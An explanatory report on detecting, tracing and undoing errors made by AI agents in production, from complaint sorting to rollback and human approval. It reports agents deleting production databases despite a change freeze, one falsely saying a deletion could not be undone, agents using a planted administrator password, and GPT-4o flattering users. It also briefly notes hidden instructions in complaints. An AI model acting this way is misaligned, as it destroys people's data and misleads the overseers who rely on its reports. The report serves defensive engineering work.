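Nobody at the shop can read 200,000 orders a day, and a few chosen at random would probably all be correct. Whoever checks them should choose orders for children's shoes, which the agent's edit was meant to change. If the shop sells 4,000 pairs a day, about a quarter of those orders have the wrong tax, and a random ten of them would have a 94% chance of including at least one error. The checker needs to know the correct tax rate and should search for the shoes by product name, because a search by category would miss the orders with the error.

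### From a complaint to a correction

A complaint helps only if somebody turns it into a correction. At the shop, this takes eight steps, and each can fail:

| Step | What the shop does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Brings refund requests, e-mails and calls into one list | Most affected customers say nothing |
| Remove duplicates | Merges several messages about the same order | Staff merge different customers' complaints and lose count of them |
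| Group by symptom | Puts all complaints about tax together | Customers describe the same error in different ways |
| Match the start date | Compares the first affected orders with recent changes | The fault is older than the first complaint |
| Reproduce | Places the same order in a test copy | The test copy has a category for every product |
| Undo or repair | Restores the old version or corrects the code | Earlier orders still have the wrong tax |
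| Add a check | Recalculates the tax on every order | The next error takes a different form |
| Tell the user | Refunds the tax and explains the error | Customers hear nothing and stop reporting |

### Sorting complaints by subject

After the full release, about 1,000 customers a day pay the wrong tax, and about 100 of them complain, adding to the usual 2,000 daily refund requests. That total varies by about 45 (the square root of 2,000) by chance, so an extra 100 is hard to detect. An alarm set at 2,100 requests would go off on only about half of the days with the error, and by chance on about five normal days a year. Weekends and sales would add many more false alarms.

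Sorting the requests by subject makes the error easy to see. Suppose customers normally send 5 complaints a day about tax, and the error raises that to about 105. An alarm set at 15 a day would go off by chance about once in 12 years, but the new complaints would trigger it within four hours of reaching their full rate. Even if staff filed four out of five of the new complaints under the wrong subject, the rest would almost certainly trigger it. The shop would have to watch every subject, but 200 subjects of this size would produce only about one false alarm every three weeks.

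Sorting would also help during the 1% canary, as long as the shop records which version handled each order. The canary's customers normally send one tax complaint every 20 days, and the error adds one a day, so three complaints in three days would be strong evidence of a fault. The test on all refund requests needed 160 days.

*Smart Issue Detection for Large-Scale Online Service Systems Using Multi-Channel Data* (Chen and Pei, 2024) describes SkyNet, a similar system at ByteDance. SkyNet sorts messages from users by subject, predicts the normal number for each subject from recent history, and raises an alarm when the count is too high. It groups messages that fit no known subject by similarity and raises an alarm if a group becomes unusually large.

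Chen and Pei ran SkyNet on ten months of past data from three large online services. Developers confirmed 93.0% of its 2,790 alarms as real problems, and it found 58 of the 62 severe problems on record. It would have found 33 of these from complaints on known subjects alone. Grouping the unfamiliar complaints added 19, and social media posts added another 6. A team that sorts complaints into a fixed list should therefore also have someone read the complaints filed under "other".

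One severe problem that SkyNet missed occurred in a trial with few users, who sent too few complaints to trigger an alarm. Chen and Pei suggest setting the alarm threshold relative to the number of people who have the feature. The figure of 58 out of 62 also excludes any error that nobody found.

An older system, Tencent's *iFeedback* (2019), looked for unusual combinations of words in users' messages. Tencent used it in tens of services over ten months, according to the programme of the ASE 2019 software engineering conference. Chen and Pei report that 76.2% of its alarms were correct and that it found 93.2% of severe problems. The two systems' results are only roughly comparable because they ran on different services.

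The number of complaints is an imperfect guide to how serious a fault is. In *Can User Feedback Help Issue Detection?*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied a year of feedback on WeChat and five related services, 50.4 million messages in all. Depending on the service, 11 to 67% of the messages reported a fault. Many of the others were questions or suggestions. More serious faults generally drew more reports, but one serious fault drew only 15, while one of the least serious drew 10,500. In most of the services, neither an angry tone nor the length of a message helped to identify serious faults.

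Language models can take over some of the sorting. *TickIt* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one used at ByteDance's cloud service to pick out urgent support requests and recognise repeats of a known problem. In the main test, 81.8% of the requests it marked as urgent were urgent, and it found 91.2% of the urgent ones. For repeats, the corresponding scores were 93.2% and 84.7%. However, the urgency test used only 160 requests that the system had already passed on and staff had rated, so it couldn't count urgent requests that the system had ignored from the start.

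Grouping reports by symptom can also split one fault into several. *A Roadmap towards Intelligent Operations for Reliable Cloud Computing Systems* (2023) notes that a single incident can give different customers different symptoms, and proposes linking their requests through the system's alerts. This works for a crash, but a silent error may produce no alert. At the shop, one such error might lead one customer to complain about the tax, another to report an invoice that doesn't match the advertised price, and a third to say only that the shoes cost too much.

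### Six weeks of complaints about Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was getting worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. Anthropic doesn't say whether an agent made any of them, so the case is evidence about user reports, not about agents' mistakes.

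| Change | In effect | Checks before release | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten long waits | 4 March to 7 April | Internal tests found slightly worse results and much shorter waits | Users found it less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an hour's break | 26 March to 10 April | Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, use by staff | It became forgetful and repetitive |
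| An instruction to keep messages short | 16 to 20 April | Several weeks of internal testing | The quality of its code fell |

Only the second change contained a programming error. Claude Code should have deleted the old reasoning once, but it did so again at every turn for the rest of the session, so it kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic knew the first change would make results slightly worse but misjudged how much users would mind, which internal tests couldn't have settled.

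Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it struggled to distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. Its tests and its employees' use didn't reproduce the problems. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. The first two changes were both in effect for 12 days, and a complaint from that period that Claude Code had become less capable could have been about either.

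The deletion error took over a week to find. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and a separate change to how Claude Code displays its reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions. During the same investigation, Anthropic found the third problem by removing lines from the instructions and measuring the effect of each with a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop. The earlier complaints helped expose this third problem within four days of its release.

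Some users did much of the investigating themselves. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 of her session files and found that Claude Code had shifted from researching a problem first to editing straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of her claims, but a report like this is far more useful to engineers than a remark that the product feels worse.

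Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the same version as the public, and that it would run a broad set of tests on every change to the instructions. It also promised a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that might reduce quality. These remedies are sensible, but a gradual release helps only if some measurement shows the loss of quality, and the list has little on sorting reports faster.

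Anthropic also plans to give its automated code reviewer more context. When it reran the reviewer on the faulty change, Claude Opus 4.7 found the error once it had all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless changes the reviewer would also have flagged.

### Finding when the fault began

The date when complaints increase can point to the wrong change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to one model went to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how traffic was distributed increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Complaints jumped that day, but the original fault was more than three weeks old, and Anthropic didn't immediately connect the jump to the traffic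 change. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none.

The same could happen at the shop. If the supplier sends the incomplete product list two weeks after the agent's edit, the complaints will start only after the list arrives. Staff should therefore check the complaints against changes to data and settings as well as releases. They should use the time of the affected orders for this, because customers may complain days later. If 100 of a day's affected customers complain, they will have placed about four orders an hour, and the first would on average come about a quarter of an hour after the error began. That is precise enough to pick out one release when there are 20 a day.

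Engineers then have to reproduce the fault. In 2025, Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so they often couldn't examine the bad answers. One of the faults also appeared only some of the time, even when the question was the same. The shop can reproduce faults more easily if every complaint includes an order number, because staff can run that order through both the old and the new code.

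### Repairing the fault and answering the user

An agent that repairs a fault should see the customer's message about it. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in chat answers and asked models to improve the answers. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors when it received a simulated user's comment and 86.3% without one. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 77.9% and 42.7%.

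When Gemini 3 Flash fixed the error only with the comment, a stronger model acting as judge preferred the corrected answer in just 54.6% of cases. The experiment used chat answers, so the figures may not apply to code. Still, the shop should confirm a repair by recalculating the tax on the orders customers complained about, rather than by asking a model which version looks better. Those orders can then become permanent tests. Anthropic similarly added a test for unexpected characters to its release process in 2025, after a fault put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers.

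Answering users encourages them to keep reporting, and they may notice if the repair is incomplete. InfoQ cites coverage in Fortune that some Claude Code users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's first response, which implied that nothing was wrong. After Anthropic announced that it had removed the instruction about short messages, a Reddit user reported that the instruction was still there. During the 2025 faults, Anthropic posted updates on a public status page, *Model output quality* (2025). Once its engineers understood one of those faults, they noticed that it also matched complaints about another model, Claude Opus 3, and they reversed the change there too.

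### Misleading complaints and silent users

Complaints always come after some harm. If customers first look at the receipt when the shoes arrive three days later, about 3,000 people will have paid the wrong tax before anyone complains.

The assumption that 1 in 10 complains may also be too optimistic. *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (2026) describes a tool that explains why a test failed. Developers gave feedback on only about 0.2% of its findings, which was more than the typical tool of this kind received. People probably care more about their own money than about rating a tool. But if the shop's customers were equally quiet, 1,000 wrong orders a day would lead to only about two complaints, and even the sorted count would hardly change.

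Users can't see some errors, including many of those in Wu's system, and are pleased by others. A customer who pays too little tax, for example, has no reason to complain. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the small group of users who tried it before the release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' ratings and released it. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. It had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, and believes this probably made the flattery worse.

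Reports can also be mistaken. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes from a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, using only models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of votes that rejected both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner stayed flat in 2024. People had apparently become harder to please as AI improved. A slow rise in complaints is therefore weak evidence that a product has got worse, but this effect would hardly explain a sudden jump. A company can distinguish higher expectations from a worse product by having people rate an unchanged old version during the same period.

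People can send false complaints too, for example to get a refund or to make the shop withdraw a competitor's product. Asking for an order number and checking the order would stop most false complaints. The danger is greater if an agent reads the complaints and can change the system, because somebody could hide instructions to the agent in a message. The agent should be able to sort complaints but not act on them.

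Finally, a program that uses another program's output usually doesn't report mistakes in it. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ points out that a person working with Claude Code notices a drop in quality and can correct it, but in an automated process it may go unnoticed until several tasks later. A business customer's accounting software might accept the shop's invoices for years, because 20% is a legal tax rate. The shop could ask such customers to compare the tax with their own records and have their software return any invoice that doesn't match.

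## Undoing a change and deciding which changes may go unattended

Once the shop has found its tax error, it has to stop the wrong charges and then deal with the ones it has already made. To return to the earlier version, it needs a record of who changed what and when, a copy of that version, and a tested procedure for restoring it.

For code, the version history provides a record of changes and a copy of each earlier version. Settings and stored data often have neither unless the company arranges it. The record should also show whether a person or an agent acted, which the approvals at Bashi AI did not.

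The copy has to include everything the old version needs to run. For an agent that changes its own configuration, Lonkar lists tool versions, feature flags, the settings that direct traffic, and any steps for converting stored data back.

A documented undo command can fail in ways that only a test reveals. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested the usual command for undoing a commit in Git, a widely used program for tracking changes to code. The command worked in ordinary cases, but when a colleague had made a commit after the agent's, it removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

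Reverting a change can also be the wrong remedy. If the shop's old code charged the standard rate on all shoes, then under the new tax rule it would charge the wrong tax on all 4,000 pairs of children's shoes sold each day, while the agent's version gets only 1,000 wrong. The shop should correct the agent's code instead.

### Effects that need a correcting action

Restoring the old code doesn't refund anyone. According to Waghmare and Sufi, exact restoration has three requirements: a complete record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider who has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A payment fails the third. They sort agents' actions into five classes and suggest a rule for each:

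| Class | Example at the shop | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading the product list | Act |
| Restorable | Editing a help page that nobody outside has seen | Act, then notify |
| Compensable, at a known and limited cost | Charging a customer, with a refund if the amount is wrong | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Removing a colleague's access to the database | Ask every time |
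| Irreversible | E-mailing customers | Never act without a person |

A refund is a correcting action, also called compensation. If the error lasts 30 days after the full release, the shop owes about 30,000 customers 15 euros each, or about 450,000 euros in total. It also has to correct the invoices and its tax return.

Correcting actions can go wrong too. For example, a refund may fail because the customer's card has expired. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of five agent frameworks in which restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint could lead to a double payment. A restored agent may not remember the first payment, so the shop should keep its list of completed refunds outside the agent's memory.

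The classes are less clear-cut than they appear in the table. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools with an AI's help, only 75 of the ratings matched the project's draft, and most of the others were stricter than the draft. The disagreements were partly about whether an outsider might have seen a change. The classes also describe an action that succeeds as requested. The edit to the tax file is itself restorable, even though the edited code then charges thousands of people.

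Some effects can wait until somebody has checked the work. *Cordon* (2026) proposes treating an agent's whole task as one transaction and holding back its external effects until the task passes validation. The shop could similarly hold its invoices for a day while the outcome check recalculates the tax.

### Later work that rests on the error

The longer an error goes unnoticed, the more valid work accumulates after it. Restoring the shop's database to the day before the agent's edit would remove the wrong amounts, but it would also delete the 200,000 orders placed each day since.

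Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small text files. An agent edited a file, another writer changed a different paragraph, and the researchers then undid the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy erased the later work every time. A program that merged the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the other writer's. When both edits were on the same line, the program stopped and left the file as it was. This is safe but leaves the repair to a person.

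The same problem arises when other programs have used the wrong result. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *DART* that restoring one failed step can leave later steps depending on a history that no longer exists, so their system checks whether a local restore is still valid before allowing it. At the shop, the wrong tax may have passed into invoices, monthly accounts and business customers' own records. Staff have to trace and correct each of these, and this is when a complete record of changes is most useful.

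### Repair agents that undo and retry

An agent that repairs a live system can try a plan and take it back if it doesn't help. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built such a system for cloud services. It has separate agents for detecting a failure, diagnosing it, repairing it and undoing a failed repair. The main rule is that no completed attempt may leave the system worse than before:

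1. The system records its current state and calculates a severity score, a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service guarantees and lost capacity.
2. The repair agent carries out a plan of at most 20 commands.
3. If the severity is no higher than before, the changes stay. If it is higher, or the system has crashed, the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last.
4. If the problem remains, the repair agent tries another plan, up to a limit of nine retries.

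Severity may rise temporarily. In one of the researchers' examples, it rises from 12 to 18 while the agent moves programs off a server, then falls to 9, and the changes stay. In another, the agent installs a faulty version and severity rises from 15 to 30, so the undo agent returns the system to a severity of 15.

Using GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems in the AIOpsLab benchmark when it could undo failed repairs and try again. It solved only 3 when it could retry but not undo, and 2 with a single attempt. Failed repairs left in place evidently made the next attempt harder. However, the test is small, and AIOpsLab's standard for a successful repair is weak. STRATUS also solved 9 of 18 problems in ITBench, but it solved 8 of those by restarting programs, which Chen and colleagues admit may not work in practice.

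The guarantee holds only if agents change the system one at a time and every undo restores the earlier state exactly. STRATUS therefore rejects or replaces commands that can't be undone. For example, it moves a file to a backup drive instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues concede that perfect undo isn't practical for everything, such as an application's internal data or its interactions with outside systems. Their lock also controls only the agents, so customers would keep placing orders during a repair.

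A silent error doesn't affect the severity score. If an agent repaired the shop's checkout but made it charge the wrong tax, the alerts would clear, severity would fall, and the rule would keep the change.

Later designs restrict the agent further or add correcting actions. In *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), the repair agent can choose from only seven types of action, and a separate program checks each plan before it runs and explains any rejection. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) combines a return to a checkpoint with a correcting action, where one exists, for each action the agent has taken since then. There is little evidence on how such methods work in real use. The review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) found that evidence on making agent applications reliable comes mainly from code repositories and test systems,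 with only one study from production.

### What decides the damage in a database

In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) asked whether the damage depends mostly on the model, the agent's permissions or the database engine (the program that stores the data). They built an artificial shop with production and test data and marked every 50th production record as protected. They then gave agents ordinary but risky requests, such as cleaning up the test data or freeing disk space. After each trial, a program compared the data with their earlier state and counted protected records as lost only if the engine's recovery features couldn't restore them.

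The main experiment had 9,468 trials, with six small open models and nine engines. These are the results for the four main models when the agent had the engine's standard permissions and nobody had prepared a backup:

| Engine | Trials with loss before recovery | After recovery | Excluding the backup copy of the orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| ClickHouse | 16% | 4% | 4% |
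| MongoDB | 7% | 7% | 1% |
| Kafka | 11% | 11% | 3% |
| OpenSearch | 11% | 11% | 3% |
| Valkey | 13% | 13% | 11% |
| PostgreSQL | 14% | 14% | 5% |
| MySQL | 15% | 15% | 7% |
| SQLite | 16% | 16% | 6% |

The database engines differed more in how much data they could recover than in how much the agents destroyed. Cassandra was among the worst before recovery but had no permanent losses, because it saves a copy of a table before anyone empties or deletes it. Permanent losses occurred in 3.0 to 16.8% of trials depending on the model, which mattered about as much as the engine.

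More than half of the permanent losses affected only a backup copy of the orders, stored beside the originals. In many of these cases, the instruction was to remove everything not on a list, and the list omitted the backup. The last column is therefore a better guide to the loss of original data.

A separate experiment without any model applied scripted mistakes to four engines. Without preparation, 68 of 80 combinations of mistake and engine permanently destroyed protected records. With the minimum backup that each vendor recommends, none did. But the researchers made the backup just before the mistake and nobody added valid records afterwards, so the experiment did not test whether recovery would preserve later work.

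Narrower permissions helped only where they blocked the command that caused the loss. They eliminated the loss of original records on Valkey and Kafka but made almost no difference on PostgreSQL, where agents could still delete individual rows. Some agents that couldn't empty a table deleted its rows instead. In 106 trials with narrower permissions, the agent saw an administrator's password that the researchers had planted in the data, and it used the password in 24 of them.

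These percentages don't apply to the strongest current agents, which the study didn't test. Some also depend on how the researchers set up the engines. For example, they had removed the log of changes, which might have helped MySQL recover. The finding about recovery is more general, since it follows from documented features of the engines.

Those features offer little protection against silent errors. Cassandra saves a copy before someone deletes a table, but not before someone changes a price. ClickHouse can restore a deleted table for eight minutes by default, while the shortest silence span in Wu's first study was 13 hours. In 19 of 612 trials where the agent had to fix a failing revenue report, it deleted production orders but no protected records, so the study's main measure did not count the loss.

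The agent's own report is a poor guide to what needs restoring. At least 20% of the trials with damage ended without a usable report, mostly because the agent ran out of turns before writing one. Kaya and colleagues recommend comparing the data before and after the change instead.

### Replit, Kiro and PocketOS

In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted the production database of SaaStr, a community for software companies, even though SaaStr's founder had declared a freeze on changes. The agent then told him that the deletion could not be rolled back, but Replit's rollback restored the data.

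The usual explanation for what happened at Replit is that the agent's development work and the live site shared a database. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* by building two versions of a similar project. When the project's tests used the production database, current models wiped its records in about half of the sessions. When the tests used a temporary database, the records survived in all 15 sessions. The experiment can't show exactly what happened at Replit, but it is good evidence that separating the databases prevents this kind of mistake.

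In April 2026, an agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a car-rental software company. The agent was working on a test environment that was not fully separated from production, and an access token it found in an unrelated file worked on both. The backups were not separated from the live data either. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the hosting company Railway stored both on the same volume and let a single command delete them without confirmation. Railway later recovered the data from its own backups. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway also extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. That delay leaves enough time to reverse an obvious deletion, but probably not one that nobody notices at first.

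The cause of the Amazon case is disputed. The Financial Times reported that in December 2025, engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to a customer-facing system. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that Amazon blames misconfigured access controls, not AI. Amazon says the engineer had broader permissions than expected, Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected only one service, a tool for analysing costs, in one of Amazon's two regions in mainland China.

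Amazon has a reasonable point, since a person or a script with those permissions could also have deleted the environment. Nobody has published figures showing whether agents do this more often. But the agent reportedly chose the action, so the two accounts are compatible. Under either account, the missing safeguard was approval by a second person. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for production access.

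### A rule for unattended changes

*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) proposes a rule for platforms that improve their own agents automatically. A change may go live unattended only if the platform has kept the old version and the check that approves the change has a measured strength above a minimum. Otherwise, the platform refuses and records the reason.

On their own platform, changes to an agent's instructions, tool definitions and skills may go ahead unattended, but changes to the model's weights need a person's approval. The platform keeps the old weights, but a language-model judge approves the new ones, and Wang and Qi found that such a judge can fail without any sign. In 9 of 37 configurations, a judge that should have penalised unbalanced training data gave the same score however unbalanced the data were.

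Wang and Qi measure strength by comparing a check with a trusted reference. In one test, the reference judged 38 of 80 runs by an airline-booking agent correct and 42 incorrect. A language-model judge approved 30 of the correct runs and 4 of the incorrect ones, so it approved 34 in total and rejected 46. Its strength is:

(30 × 38 − 4 × 8) / √(34 × 46 × 38 × 42) = 0.70

The first product is correct approvals times correct rejections, and the second is wrong approvals times wrong rejections. A perfect check scores 1, and one that approves everything scores 0. The score of 0.70 has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 0.36 to 1.00, because the 80 runs covered only 20 tasks and the mistakes came from three of them.

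They also tested two ways of undoing a change to an agent's instructions. After they restored the saved text, the agent's results matched the original's as closely as two runs of the original matched each other. When a model wrote the undo without seeing the old text, the match was 16 percentage points worse than normal variation would explain. While the changes were live, they altered the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation. Undoing a change can't repair results that users have already received.

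The experiments support keeping the old version more strongly than they support requiring any particular minimum strength of check. Weaker checks seemed to select worse changes, but the difference could easily be chance. The only changes Wang and Qi tested from start to finish were changes to instructions, on a benchmark.

The shop's tax edit could satisfy both conditions. The old code is in the archive. If the shop compared its tax check with a reference on 80 random orders, there is a 67% chance that none would have the error. If the reference also uses the standard rate for a blank category, the two will give the same results however many orders the shop tests. The rule would then allow the edit, and the saved copy would help only once somebody noticed the error.

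The rule doesn't limit the harm done before that point. The shop could estimate that harm by multiplying the daily cost of a plausible error by the number of days it might stay hidden. At 15,000 euros a day, 60 days of wrong tax cost 900,000 euros, while an independent outcome check that finds the error on the first day keeps the cost near 15,000. The shop might then let the edit go unattended only if that check exists. Nobody appears to have tested such a limit, and the owner has to guess the size of an error that nobody has imagined.

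### Whether human approval is any better

Requiring a person's approval is slow, and the review is often superficial. Chen and colleagues argue that people can hardly keep up with the number of failures in a modern cloud, and a service that is down loses money while approval is pending. At the company that He and colleagues studied, many approvals were no more than a click.

Requests for approval add up quickly. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 recorded runs in which no attack took place, and the rules would have required approval 1,904 times. Of the 770 runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request for approval. A company with 1,000 such runs a day would face about 1,600 requests. At one minute each, these would keep more than three people busy full time, and few reviewers would look carefully at the last hundred.

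An attentive person can still prevent a lot of damage. In Wang, Alam and colleagues' replications, none of the five models caused harm when a user had to confirm its actions. But the user was a program that approved only what the task required and could not tire, so the result is an upper limit on what approval can achieve.

Evidence from real incidents is weaker. In *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), 8% of the records on agents that needed approval involved real harm, compared with 54% of those on fully autonomous agents. Kumar and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that autonomy caused the difference, because the two groups contain different kinds of report. For example, reports of accidents usually involve harm, while most reports of attacks that researchers only demonstrated do not.

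Amazon has nevertheless moved back towards human review. After outages of its shopping site in March 2026, it added checks by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools directly, and that an engineer had followed wrong advice that an agent took from an outdated internal page.

Approval by a reviewer would probably have done little to prevent the shop's tax error, since the edit looks sensible. Wang and Qi's rule requires the strength of an automatic check to be measured but accepts a person's signature without any measurement. An owner who relies on approval should measure its strength the same way, by adding a few deliberately wrong edits to the review queue, counting how many the reviewers approve, and removing the wrong edits before release.
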